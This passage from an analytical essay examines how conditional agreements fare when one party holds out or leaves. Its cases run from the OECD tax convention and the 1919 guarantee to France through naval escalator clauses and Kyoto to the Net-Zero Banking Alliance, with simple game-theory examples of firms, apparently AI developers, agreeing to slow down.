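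A threshold of 513 or less would have removed the American veto on paper. But the convention could then have taken effect without almost half of the companies it was meant to cover, and American companies could have been taxed twice on the same profits if the United States gave no relief. The drafters seem to have recognised this, since under Article 48 the ratifying countries must consider whether enough of the states that would have to prevent double taxation have joined.

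The United States can block the Amount A convention, and a minority of its senators is enough to do so. OECD Pillars' *OECD releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention* notes that the Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds majority. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can therefore stop a convention that more than 140 governments negotiated.

The convention never reached this test. The OECD's *Inclusive Framework releases new multilateral convention to address tax challenges of globalisation* (2023) announced the text in October 2023, but EY's *OECD releases Multilateral Convention to implement Pillar One Amount A* (2023) noted that it was not yet open for signature. Negotiators still had no consensus by January 2025 (EY, 2025). International Tax Review's *Amount B reservations holding up pillar one agreement, OECD reveals* reported that only one member objected to the convention,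 over Amount B, a separate part of the package. Because the talks required consensus, even a country with no points could hold up the text before the points test applied.

A presidential memorandum ended American participation in the Amount A convention on 20 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *US participation in OECD/G20 Inclusive Framework Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A*. The convention is still not in force. In April 2026, EY (2026) described members as interested in resuming discussions about taxing the digital economy, a much earlier stage than ratifying a finished text.

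A country can have leverage without a formal veto. The companion scheme, a global minimum tax, has no participation threshold because each country enacts it in its own law. The United States still obtained an arrangement that exempts US-based groups from the tax's main charges, after Congress had considered retaliatory taxes on foreign investors. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) announced that 147 countries and jurisdictions had accepted the package containing this arrangement.

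### How much a holdout can charge

A power index shows who can block an agreement. How much a blocker can demand for its consent depends on what it would lose by joining and how much the others would gain.

In the four-firm example, the firm with a cost of 9 would end up at −1 if all four slowed down, so under unanimity it would join only if paid at least 1. The other three would each gain 3 from the agreement, so together they would pay up to 9. Any payment between 1 and 9 leaves everyone at least as well off as with no agreement.

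Where the payment falls in that range depends on how the firms bargain. Full participation creates a total gain of 8. Unanimity gives all four firms the same power to block, so the Shapley method, which divides gains by the same reasoning as the power index, gives each firm 2. Each willing firm then pays the holdout 1, for a total of 3. If the three willing firms instead negotiate as a bloc and split the gain evenly with the holdout, they pay 5 and the holdout ends up with 4.

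This range exists only if the three willing firms cannot, or will not, go ahead alone. If they can, each gets 1 without the holdout and 3 with it, so together they would pay at most 6 for it to join. The holdout would get 6 by racing while the others slowed, so it would need a payment of 7 to accept −1 instead, and no payment would satisfy both sides. The group as a whole also does better without the holdout, with a total of 9 when three firms slow and 8 when all four do. Under unanimity, the willing firms might therefore pay to bring in a firm that the group would do better without. With a weakest-link benefit, the three cannot usefully go ahead alone, so the full range from 1 to 9 returns.

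### Real losses and bluffs

A firm may hold out for money even when it would gain by joining. An ordinary firm with a cost of 5 gains 3 from full participation and needs no payment, but under unanimity its refusal does the same damage as the high-cost firm's. It can copy the high-cost firm's complaint that slowing down would drive investors away, and ask for the same money.

The other firms often cannot tell whether a holdout would really lose by joining, because only its managers know how long its cash will last, how far behind its next model is or what its investors have threatened. A firm that would lose also has reason to exaggerate its loss, since it needs only 1 but might get 9. So proof that a holdout would lose by joining does not show that it needs as much as it demands.

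Suppose the three willing firms can make one final offer, and let *r* be the chance that the holdout's cost really is 9. If they offer nothing, only an ordinary firm accepts, and their expected gain is 9(1 − *r*). If they offer 1, or slightly more, either kind of firm accepts and they keep about 8. Paying is better when 8 > 9(1 − *r*), which means *r* > 1/9, so it can be better even if they think the holdout is probably bluffing.

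But a reputation for paying would encourage firms to claim a high cost. If two of the four firms do so and ask for 1 each, the other two can pay them and still keep 4 between them. If three firms do, the fourth has to hand over its entire gain of 3, and if all four do, no firm is left to pay.

A long refusal is some evidence that a holdout would really lose by joining. An ordinary firm forgoes a gain of 3 for every period without an agreement, while a high-cost firm forgoes nothing unless someone was going to pay it to join. The evidence is weak if the expected payment is large enough to make waiting worthwhile for an ordinary firm that is bluffing. The other three firms also lose 3 each for every period they wait.

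For more than three years after the United States refused to join the Kyoto Protocol, its supporters could not tell whether Russia was holding out for better terms or did not want to join. Russia's emissions target was easy to meet and would leave it with spare allowances to sell, which suggested that it was bargaining. But Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, argued publicly that the protocol would hold back Russian growth, and the American exit had lowered the price those allowances were likely to bring. Russian officials disagreed among themselves, so the government may not have had a settled view.

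Sometimes negotiators want to join but lack the power to commit their side. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, but he never submitted it to the Senate, presumably because it had no chance of approval there, as Hovi and colleagues suggest. Better terms help with a holdout like this only if they win over the people who are refusing. In a company, those people could be the board or the largest investors.

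## Promises that lapsed because one party refused

Unlike Clinton, President Woodrow Wilson submitted his agreement to the Senate. Under the treaty, which he sent in July 1919, the United States would come to France's aid if Germany attacked without provocation. The Senate never considered it. Britain had signed a matching treaty with France that would take effect only if the United States ratified the American one, so neither treaty took effect.

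### Britain's guarantee to France

Wilson and David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, offered both guarantees to the French premier, Georges Clemenceau, on 14 March 1919, according to Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *A Mad President Breaks the Atlantic Alliance* (2025). France wanted to separate the Rhineland, the area west of the Rhine, from the rest of Germany to keep German armies away from the French border. Lloyd George hoped that a guarantee would persuade France to settle for less. According to Nelson, a historian of the talks, Clemenceau accepted but also demanded physical safeguards. He obtained an Allied occupation of the Rhineland, due to last fifteen years.

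The condition took its final form on 27 June, the day before the signing. Article II said that Britain's treaty "will only come into force when the latter is ratified", meaning the American treaty. The minutes of that day's discussion, in the Office of the Historian's *Notes of a Meeting Held at President Wilson's House* (1919), show that Lloyd George saw the danger of a veto elsewhere in the text. The American draft required approval from the Council of the League of Nations, the international body that the peace conference was creating, and one member could have blocked it. The British draft therefore required only a majority of the Council, but it still allowed the US Senate to block Britain's treaty by refusing to ratify the American one.

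According to the minutes, the text was read to Clemenceau and he approved it, and its preamble repeated the condition, though some historians think he overlooked the word "only". *Lloyd George and the Lost Peace*, a Reviews in History review of a book by the historian Antony Lentin, points out how well the wording suited Britain. Britain would never have to defend France alone, and if the United States committed itself, a German attack would become much less likely.

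The Senate objected mainly to the League, and some of the League's opponents, including the Republican leader Henry Cabot Lodge, had been sympathetic to protecting France. Tocqueville 21's *Clemenceau* recounts that the Senate declined to approve the Versailles peace treaty in November 1919 and again in March 1920, after Wilson refused to make changes, and that the guarantee to France lapsed as a result. The Senate never voted on the guarantee and returned it to the State Department in 1935, according to the Office of the Historian's *Status of the Treaties of the Conference*.

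The Marlborough Express' *Anglo-French Defensive Treaty* (1919) reported that Britain and France exchanged ratifications in November 1919 anyway, but Andrew Bonar Law, a senior minister, told Parliament that Britain's obligations still depended on the Americans. A year later John Seely, a former war minister, attacked the "extraordinary doctrine" that Britain's duty to France should lapse because a powerful neighbour stood aside. Hansard (1920) records Bonar Law's answer that if the United States refused, the government would decide what to do in light of the circumstances. In January 1922 Britain offered France a new guarantee that did not depend on the Americans, and the Associated Press published the text in *Defense Pact Text Revealed*. Those talks failed too. Britain finally guaranteed the Franco-German border, together with Italy, in the Locarno treaties of 1925.

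Britain had already ratified its promise, and only the condition in Article II kept it from taking effect. But the British government took about two years to offer a replacement when it could have done so within months, so the condition also suited a government that was reluctant to commit. France had meanwhile kept its side of the bargain. The Versailles treaty, which left the Rhineland in Germany, came into force on 10 January 1920, and France could not withdraw its consent when the guarantee did not take effect.

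### Rules of war that needed every belligerent

Article 2 of *Hague Convention IV*, the 1907 agreement on land warfare, applied the rules only between parties to the convention, "and then only if all the belligerents are parties". Lawyers call this a general participation clause. The 1899 version, which Legal Tools reproduces, had a similar clause, under which the rules stopped binding anyone once a non-party joined either side. Such a clause spares an army from following rules that an enemy's ally is free to ignore. It also requires every belligerent to be a party, though nobody can know in advance who the belligerents will be.

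Serbia and Montenegro had signed the 1907 convention but never ratified it, and both were at war within the first days of the First World War. So, strictly, the convention did not apply even between Germany and France, which had both ratified it. Montenegro had perhaps half a million people, yet its failure to ratify was enough to suspend the convention for all the great powers. It probably didn't intend this, since several other governments had also signed in 1907 and then not ratified.

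The clause seems to have changed little in practice. Governments kept citing the Hague rules and accusing each other of breaking them, and all the first belligerents had ratified the 1899 convention, which had very similar rules. Armies committed serious violations, but these are hard to attribute to Montenegro's failure to ratify the 1907 convention.

In 1929 governments revised the Geneva Convention on wounded soldiers and added one on prisoners of war. Both remained binding among the belligerents that had joined, even if others had not. That mattered in the Second World War, because neither the Soviet Union nor Japan had ratified the convention on prisoners. Under a clause like the one of 1907, their absence would have cancelled it even between Germany and Britain. More than half of the Soviet soldiers whom Germany captured died, compared with a few per cent of British and American ones.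 Nazi ideology explains much of that difference, but the western prisoners were still covered by a treaty that their governments could invoke.

The Hague clause came up again at Nuremberg, where the Allies tried leading Nazis. Defence lawyers argued that the 1907 rules had not applied because several belligerents were not parties. The tribunal held in its 1946 judgment that it did not need to settle the point, because by 1939 all civilised nations recognised the rules as a statement of the existing laws and customs of war. Custom binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty. The preamble to the 1899 *Convention with Respect to the Laws and Customs of War on Land* had already tried to keep some protection for people in cases that the treaty's rules did not cover.

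Customary law allowed the tribunal to punish crimes afterwards, but it gave weak protection during the war. In September 1941 Wilhelm Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, objected to orders for the treatment of Soviet prisoners, arguing that general international law protected them even without the 1929 convention. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel overruled him.

### The Soviet halt to nuclear tests

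On 29 July 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would unconditionally stop all nuclear explosions from 6 August until 1 January 1986, and would continue the halt after that if the United States stopped too. Safronchuk (1985), the Soviet envoy to the United Nations, circulated the statement to other governments in *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative*.

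Gorbachev repeatedly moved the deadline on his nuclear test ban while the United States kept testing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* traced the changes up to spring 1986.

| Date of the Soviet announcement | How long the halt would last |
|---|---|
| July 1985 | Until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States stopped testing |
| January 1986 | Until 31 March 1986 |
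| March 1986 | Until the next American test, which came on 10 April |
| After the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 | Until 6 August 1986 |
| August 1986 | Until 1 January 1987 |
| December 1986 | Until the first American test of 1987, which came in early February |

The Reagan administration wanted deep cuts in missiles and thought that limits on testing could play only a "more modest role", according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1985). American officials also said that a halt to testing would be hard to verify and that they needed tests for space-based missile defence, the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986) reported. In December 1985 Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors, according to Time, but the United States still did not join, which suggests that verification was not the main obstacle. That August, Reagan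 had told reporters that a halt would be fine once "we've completed ours", The Press' *Reagan not ready yet* (1985) reported.

In a secret memorandum of 8 December 1986, translated in the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), senior Soviet officials explained why the moratorium should end. They counted 23 American tests since it began and warned that holding back any longer might harm Soviet security. They proposed resuming only after the first American test of 1987, to put more pressure on Washington, and testing no more often than before the moratorium, to keep the goodwill it had earned. Their draft resolution, in the Wilson Center's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee Resolution* (1986), gave officials a week to submit plans for tests in 1987, so planning began before the United States had tested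 that year.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 26 February 1987. A defence ministry spokesman said that the button controlling its test ranges was "over there in Washington", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Test Not Part of Series* (1987). That was not quite true, because the United States had plainly refused to join the halt since 1985 and Gorbachev had still extended it several times. An American government analysis of one extension, held by the Reagan Library, concluded that Soviet leaders thought the political benefits outweighed the military risks. By December 1986 they had changed their minds, and the condition mainly helped them blame the United States.

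During the halt, American scientists installed monitoring equipment at the main Soviet test site, but the Soviets made them switch it off when testing resumed, according to NZPA's *Soviets to resume N-testing*. Gorbachev argued that the episode had shown that a ban could be verified. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium* reported that by September 1987 the Soviet Union had carried out sixteen more tests, but the two governments had agreed to begin full negotiations by 1 December on ending all tests.

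### The European Union's extra ten points

In March 2007 EU leaders made two promises about the EU's greenhouse gas emissions in 2020, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency Conclusions* (2007). Until governments concluded a global agreement, the EU committed to cutting emissions to at least 20 per cent below their 1990 level, whatever other countries did. It would raise the cut to 30 per cent if other developed countries committed themselves to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately" according to their responsibilities and capabilities.

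Stavros Dimas, the EU's environment commissioner, hoped the unconditional 20 per cent would set an example and help persuade the United States and others, according to Agence Europe's *Spring summit may choose to make targets on renewables binding*. *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?* (2012) expresses doubt that such an offer could change other countries' policies.

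No single country turned the offer down. The Copenhagen summit of December 2009 produced pledges from countries with about 80 per cent of the world's emissions, but no binding agreement. In May 2010, the European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* stated that the offer's conditions were "clearly not met".

It was less clear which offers would have met these conditions. The United States had offered to cut its emissions by about 17 per cent from their 2005 level, which was about 4 per cent below 1990. The EU's emissions in 2005 were already 7 per cent below 1990, so its unconditional 20 per cent target meant a cut of 14 per cent from 2005 (1 − 0.80/0.93), and its 30 per cent target meant a cut of about 25 per cent. The American offer was therefore much smaller than the EU's unconditional target when measured from 1990, but larger when measured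 from 2005. Japan offered a 25 per cent cut from 1990 on condition that all major economies joined an ambitious agreement. Each side could cite the other's condition as a reason its own had not been met.

The EU kept its condition even after the recession had made the higher target much cheaper. In 2008 the Commission had expected the 20 per cent cut to cost at least €70 billion a year by 2020. Two years later it estimated €48 billion for a 20 per cent cut and €81 billion for a 30 per cent cut. The higher target would have cost only €11 billion more than the EU had expected to pay for the lower one. But the recession had also left companies and governments with less money to invest.

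cep's *CO2 Reduction beyond 20% (Communication)*, from a German think tank, argued that going further alone would be costly and do nothing for the climate. Several member governments, Poland's most firmly, opposed a tougher target too. The failure at Copenhagen spared the EU from having to settle that argument, so the condition may have recorded its own lack of agreement as much as anyone else's refusal. EU emissions in 2020 turned out to be roughly 30 per cent below 1990, partly because of the pandemic.

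### What survived the refusals

| | Minimum that survived | Could outsiders judge the condition? | Did the refusing party want the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee to France | None from Britain | Yes, but it had no deadline | Partly: some senators wanted to protect France |
| Hague rules | The 1899 convention and customary law | Yes, from the list of ratifications | Probably |
| Soviet test halt | None once testing resumed | Mostly, though some American tests were unannounced | No |
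| EU offer | The 20 per cent cut | No | Yes in principle, but at a lower cost |

The biggest difference came from whether a promise included a minimum that applied even if others refused. The EU had made its 20 percent emissions cut a separate promise, so that cut still stood after the disappointment at Copenhagen and only the further ten percentage points were lost. Britain's promise to France had no minimum, so France went from a promise of immediate military help to nothing. Even a duty to consult France after an attack would have left it with some commitment.

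Anybody could check whether the United States had ratified the guarantee, but this precise condition was of limited use because the treaty set no deadline for ratification. In November 1920, eight months after the Senate's second vote on the Versailles treaty, Bonar Law could still call it premature to assume that the Americans would refuse. A deadline would have forced Britain to choose sooner between replacing its promise and admitting that it had lapsed. The problem with the EU's vague terms was different, because the EU itself decided whether others had done enough.

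How much each offer could achieve depended on what the refusing party wanted. The Reagan administration wanted to test, and each Soviet extension of the moratorium let it free ride by testing while its rival held back. The Senate's inaction had more to do with the League than with France, so the guarantee might have passed in a separate vote. Montenegro's failure to ratify looks more like neglect, and diplomats could perhaps have secured its ratification before 1914 if anyone had expected it to matter.

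### Whether the promises needed their conditions

Defenders of conditions can argue that nothing was lost, because nobody would have made the promise without the condition. The 1919 case gives this argument some support. In December 1919 Josiah Wedgwood, a member of Parliament, asked the government to rule out a separate British guarantee, calling the American obligation a "pre-condition" (Hansard, 1919). But Lloyd George had told Parliament in July that he supported the guarantee "on its merits", according to Hansard, and by 1922 he was offering one without the Americans. Britain would probably have promised something weaker on its own in 1919. A weaker but certain promise might have been worth more to France, and if Britain had offered nothing, France would have known that before it gave way on the Rhineland.

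The objection is weakest for the laws of war. Some governments may have insisted on the general participation clause in 1899 and 1907, but by 1929 Britain, France, Germany and the United States were willing to sign conventions without it. Under these conventions, each state still owed treaty duties only to other parties, but a non-party could no longer cancel the duties that parties owed each other.

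Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests for nineteen months while the United States went on testing, so a temporary halt did not require American participation. A permanent halt probably would have required it, since by the end of 1986 his own officials were warning of harm to Soviet security.

The EU's offer fits the objection best. Its leaders promised 20 per cent unconditionally but would not do the same for 30 per cent, even when the cost had fallen close to what they had once accepted for 20. Without the condition, they would very likely have offered only 20 per cent. But they attached the condition only to the further 10 points, which they were unwilling to promise alone, so other countries' refusal could not undo the 20 per cent promise.

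## How an agreement already in force unravels

Most members of an agreement depend more on what others do than the EU did when it promised its 20 per cent cut. They joined because others did, so they may leave if others leave. The agreement unravels when each departure gives another member reason to leave.

### Six members with different thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out how such chains run in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold in his model is the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person does it too, because from that point the benefits outweigh the costs. For an agreement already in force, it is easier to count the members who stay. Call a member's staying threshold the smallest number of other members that will keep it in. (A participation threshold, by contrast, belongs to the whole agreement.)

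Suppose six members, A to F, will stay only if at least 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 others do, respectively. While all six are in, each has five others, so nobody wants to leave. A would stay even if the others left, but a new government might withdraw it for its own reasons. If A leaves, the rest follow one by one, from F down to B.

| Members left | Others that each still has | Who leaves next |
|---|---|---|
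| B, C, D, E, F | 4 | F, which needs 5 |
| B, C, D, E | 3 | E, which needs 4 |
| B, C, D | 2 | D, which needs 3 |
| B, C | 1 | C, which needs 2 |
| B | 0 | B, which needs 1 |

If E's threshold were 3 instead of 4, F would still leave after A, but the chain would stop there. Each of the four remaining members would have three others, which is enough for all of them. If any one of those four then left, the other three would leave too.

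Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 acts, and everybody else joins in turn. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would act, even though the average threshold would barely change.

Average willingness is therefore a poor guide to whether an agreement will hold. The original six members need 2.5 others on average. Six members who each need four others are much more reluctant, yet if one leaves, the other five all stay because each still has four others. If two leave at once, the remaining four have only three others each, so they leave too.

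The damage also depends on which member leaves. In the original group, F's departure would cause no others, since the remaining five would still have four others each. If D left, F and E would follow, leaving A, B and C. Only A's departure would lead every other member to leave, so A is the most important member to keep, even though it needs the fewest others in order to stay.

Real members don't know their thresholds this exactly, and they don't act on them at once. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the thresholds. This can make a cascade somewhat easier to predict, but not necessarily easier to stop, because a chance departure can restart a chain of departures that had halted.

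### What the naval treaties allowed

A release clause lets a party relax its restraint if a rival does not match it. A member that can build a little more in response to a rival may not need to leave, so the clause can have the same effect as lowering E's threshold in the example. The naval powers tried such a clause twice and called it an escalator clause.

The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, capped the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan. The United States and Britain could each keep 150,000 tons of destroyers and Japan 105,500, and each of the three could keep 52,700 tons of submarines. France and Italy did not accept these caps. Article 21 therefore let any of the three exceed its own caps if it judged that new ships built by a country outside the arrangement materially affected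 its security. It had to state the increase and its reasons, and the other two could then make a proportionate increase in the same category. Winston Churchill pointed out in Parliament that exceeding a cap required only notification, and not necessarily anyone's consent (Hansard, 1936).

In July 1936 Britain announced that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit because, as the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) explained, countries outside the agreement had begun or planned more than 70 submarines in Europe. The United States "very reluctantly" followed Britain's example. Japan's proportionate share would have been about 28,000 tons, but it also wanted extra submarines, whereas Britain had claimed only destroyers. American officials replied that Japan could be the "sole judge" of its own security as long as it invoked Article 21 itself, according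 to the *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*.

By December, Britain was using the clause on much broader grounds than new ships built by a country outside the treaty. It decided to keep five old cruisers, and according to Hansard, the navy minister cited the deterioration of the general international situation. The treaty expired two weeks later. The New Zealand Herald had already complained that a safeguard had become "an instrument of disquiet", since a British worry about the Mediterranean had led to more warships in the Pacific.

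### One refusal and two more inches

The next treaty was weaker from the start. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, which the United States, Britain and France signed in March 1936, dropped the caps on total tonnage and limited only the size and guns of individual ships. Battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 14 inches. The gun limit was conditional and would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington naval treaty of 1922 failed to accept it by 1 April 1937.

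Japan, a party to the Washington treaty, was the obstacle. According to a US State Department telegram, Britain planned in January 1937 to tell Japan that the United States, France, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had agreed to a 14-inch limit on guns, with an exception for two Soviet ships. Britain would then ask whether Japan wanted to be the only country opposed. Japan answered that it would not limit the type of ship without also limiting numbers, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull reported in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)* (1937). It formally refused on 27 March (Hansard, 1937).

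The United States tried once more that summer. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, the State Department instructed its ambassador to ask whether Britain would keep to 14-inch guns, and it asked France, Italy and Japan the same question. The Otago Daily Times' *Gun Calibres* (1937) reported that Japan had decided to refuse again.

Japan had never signed the treaty, but this one article depended on its agreement. Its refusal did limited damage because the drafters had specified what would happen if the condition failed. The gun limit rose by two inches for everyone, and the rest of the treaty came into force without Japan in July 1937.

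### From 35,000 tons to 45,000

Article 25 of the 1936 treaty contained a stricter release clause, which applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits. A party could then depart from the limits as far as it thought its security required, but it had to describe the departure precisely, consult the other parties about keeping it small, and wait three months.

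By early 1938 there were reports that Japan was building battleships above 35,000 tons. Britain, France and the United States asked for information and assurances, and on 12 February Japan refused to give any, according to Hansard (1938). On 8 March Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship above the limits. He would have preferred to rely on another article, which covered other changes of circumstance. Later, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed to argue that Japan's silence left no alternative but to accept the reports.

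Britain and the United States gave notice at the end of March. France declined to use the clause unless another European power went above 35,000 tons, according to *Navy Strength*, a report in the Waikato Times. On 30 June the three governments signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. According to Hansard, Britain had wanted a lower tonnage limit but could not get agreement on one, and it intended to stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. Britain signed a similar protocol with Germany the same day.

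### Did the clause hasten the collapse?

Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937. The following April, Japanese naval circles said that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the others did. But the reports were right, and invoking the clause was a response to Japanese building, not its cause.

The clause did not drive Japan out of the treaties either. Japan announced its withdrawal in December 1934, about a year and a half before Britain used Article 21 (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). Its ambassador, Saito, said Japan objected to the fixed ratios that gave it a smaller fleet (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). The historian Stephen Pelz, cited by the US Naval Institute, dates the start of the naval race to the failed London conference of 1935–36, which also came before anyone had invoked the clause.

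There is better evidence that the clause prolonged the 1936 treaty. Hull had insisted that the United States would accept no upper limit, and had warned that it might act alone if the talks dragged on. Three months later it accepted 45,000 tons. Without Article 25, the United States would have had to leave the treaty, break it, or keep to 35,000 tons while Japan built whatever it liked. Italy joined in December 1938, after the increase, according to the official record of the *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). The treaty lasted until Britain renounced it at the outbreak of war in September 1939.

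It is unclear how much restraint was left by then. The four American battleships of the South Dakota class still kept to 35,000 tons, but the Iowa class that followed came to 45,000, so the new limit may simply have matched what the navy wanted. The United States also obtained its release by citing reports and a rival's silence. A party that wants a way out can do the same with any secretive rival, whether or not that rival has exceeded the limits.

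Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled this trade-off for trade agreements in *The optimal design of international trade institutions* (2001). In their model, escape clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable if using them carries a burden agreed in advance. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer similarly argues that flexible terms let states adjust a treaty commitment instead of violating it, but that terms that are too loose encourage opportunism. The 1936 clause imposed a modest burden, since a country using it had to explain why, wait three months and accept that the other parties could build larger ships too. In the model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, however, the possibility that a country will leave outright makes it best to cooperate less deeply from the start.

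### Kyoto's second period

The Kyoto Protocol's first targets covered 2008 to 2012, and binding limits would continue only if governments agreed on new ones. At the Cancún conference in December 2010, Japan said it would not accept a second target under any circumstances. Russia took the same position. Canada gave notice in December 2011 that it was leaving the protocol, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. It had promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it, and its environment minister put the cost of complying at around 14 billion Canadian dollars.

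Canada, Japan and Russia were probably responding more to the absence of the two largest emitters than to each other, although the sequence looks like a cascade. Japan complained that neither the United States nor China had a binding limit, and that countries with targets produced only about 27 per cent of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide. That had been a problem since the American refusal in 2001, long before Canada left. Canada made much the same complaint, and it also faced a large bill. Japan and Russia could stop at the end of the first period without breaking a promise.

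Harstad, citing the UN's climate panel, counts seven original signatories of the Kyoto Protocol that declined to contribute in its second period. The rest did not follow them. At Doha in December 2012, the EU, Norway, Switzerland, Australia and a few others took targets for 2013 to 2020. The EU, whose members made up most of this group, had already promised its 20 per cent cut regardless of what others did, so it would have stayed even if almost no one else had. The surviving agreement covered only about 15 per cent of the world's emissions. It needed acceptances from 144 parties to become legally binding, and it came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

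### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Forty-three banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with support from the United Nations. Members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030. The alliance had more than 140 members by late 2024, but then the largest American banks left within 32 days of each other.

| Date | Who left, or what changed |
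|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs |
| 20 December 2024 | Wells Fargo |
| 31 December 2024 | Citigroup and Bank of America |
| 2 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley |
| 7 January 2025 | JPMorgan Chase |
| January 2025 | Canada's six largest banks |
| March 2025 | Several large Japanese banks began to leave |
| April 2025 | The remaining members voted to loosen the alliance's temperature goal |
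| July and August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS |
| 3 October 2025 | The alliance closed after a vote of its members |

Members could leave at any time, but no release clause let a bank do less while a rival was outside, so each bank had to keep the full promise or leave. The vote in April loosened the terms for everybody, but the American banks had already left, and HSBC, Barclays and UBS left despite the change.

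The American departures look mainly like a response to shared pressure. In October 2022 nineteen state attorneys general opened an investigation into all six banks over their membership in the alliance. Republicans in Congress accused financial firms of running a "climate cartel", and in November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued three large asset managers on antitrust grounds. Donald Trump won the presidential election the same month. Each bank therefore had reason to leave even if the other five stayed. But the banks had stayed for two years after the investigation began, and the speed of the exits suggests that each departure made the remaining members more conspicuous.

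The later departures are harder to explain without contagion. Canadian banks have large American businesses, so the same pressure reached them. That pressure was weaker for Barclays, which said in August 2025 that it was leaving because most of the global banks had gone and the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. This comes close to stating a staying threshold, a level of membership below which the bank would leave. But a company may prefer to give that reason rather than admit that it wanted to leave anyway.

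The most likely explanation combines the two. Political pressure led several large members to leave almost at once, and their absence then led others to leave that would have stayed under the pressure alone. The group of six members who each needed four others had the same weakness, since it could survive one departure but not two together. More than a hundred banks were still members when the alliance stopped work, so it closed well before the chain of departures had ended.

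### When a threat to race again keeps members in

In each of these cases, the remaining members had little to threaten a leaver with. Repeated games show when a threat can work. Suppose the same four firms renew their slowdown every period. Each gets 3 if all four slow and 0 if all four race, while a firm that races alone gets 6. Three of the firms announce that if any firm races, they will race from then on.

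The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 next period. It is lower if a firm is impatient or thinks the contest may end soon. Staying in is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). Racing is worth 6 once and nothing afterwards. The threat therefore works if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 6, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

If the others need *L* periods to notice, the firm that races gets a payoff of 6 in each of them, and the condition becomes δ to the power *L* ≥ 1/2. With δ at 0.8, the threat still works after a delay of three periods (0.8³ = 0.512) but fails after four (0.8⁴ = 0.41). The naval powers took almost five months from the laying of *Yamato*'s keel to invoke their clause and three more to change the limit. That delay was tolerable because a battleship took about four years to build. An eight-month response would come too late if a rival could gain a decisive lead in six.

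The threat also has the same credibility problem as a unanimity rule, because the other three firms would each get 1 by carrying on without the leaver and 0 by racing.

A shorter punishment is easier to believe. With δ at 0.8, two periods of racing are enough to deter a firm, because it gains 3 by cheating and then loses 3 × (0.8 + 0.64) = 4.3. Punishing for two periods and then restoring the full agreement is worth 3 × 0.64/(1 − 0.8) = 9.6 to each of the other three firms, compared with 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 if they settle for a group of three. But taking the leaver back at once is worth 15 to each of them. If every firm knows that the others will forgive immediately, the threat won't deter cheating. Barrett ruled out such threats in his repeated-game model for this reason.

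Countries are less tempted to break an agreement that asks less of them. Harstad argues that agreements with undemanding pledges are more likely to enforce themselves. In his simpler model of emissions cuts, when ten countries each make the fully cooperative cut of 9 units, each gets a payoff of 40.5, and the threat to stop cutting deters cheating only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. If each cuts by 4 units instead, each gets 28, more than two thirds of the full gain, and a δ of about 0.22 is enough.

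Kyoto's negotiators tried to set a penalty in advance. A country that missed its first target had to make up the shortfall, plus another 30 per cent, in the second period, but a country with no second target avoided the penalty. The banks' alliance had no agreed penalty at all. Retaliating against Goldman Sachs would have meant lending more freely to oil and coal companies, which might have taken a little business from Goldman but would have defeated the alliance's purpose.

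## Matching offers: mechanisms and experiments

Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance had to keep the whole promise or leave. A schedule allows partial commitments that grow as others do more. One AI developer might offer to cut the computing power it uses for training by 20 per cent if its rival cuts by 10 per cent, and by 40 per cent if its rival cuts by 20. If the rival will cut by only 10 per cent, the first developer still cuts by 20. The EU's climate offer was a two-step schedule, with one cut that applied whatever others did and a larger one that depended on them.

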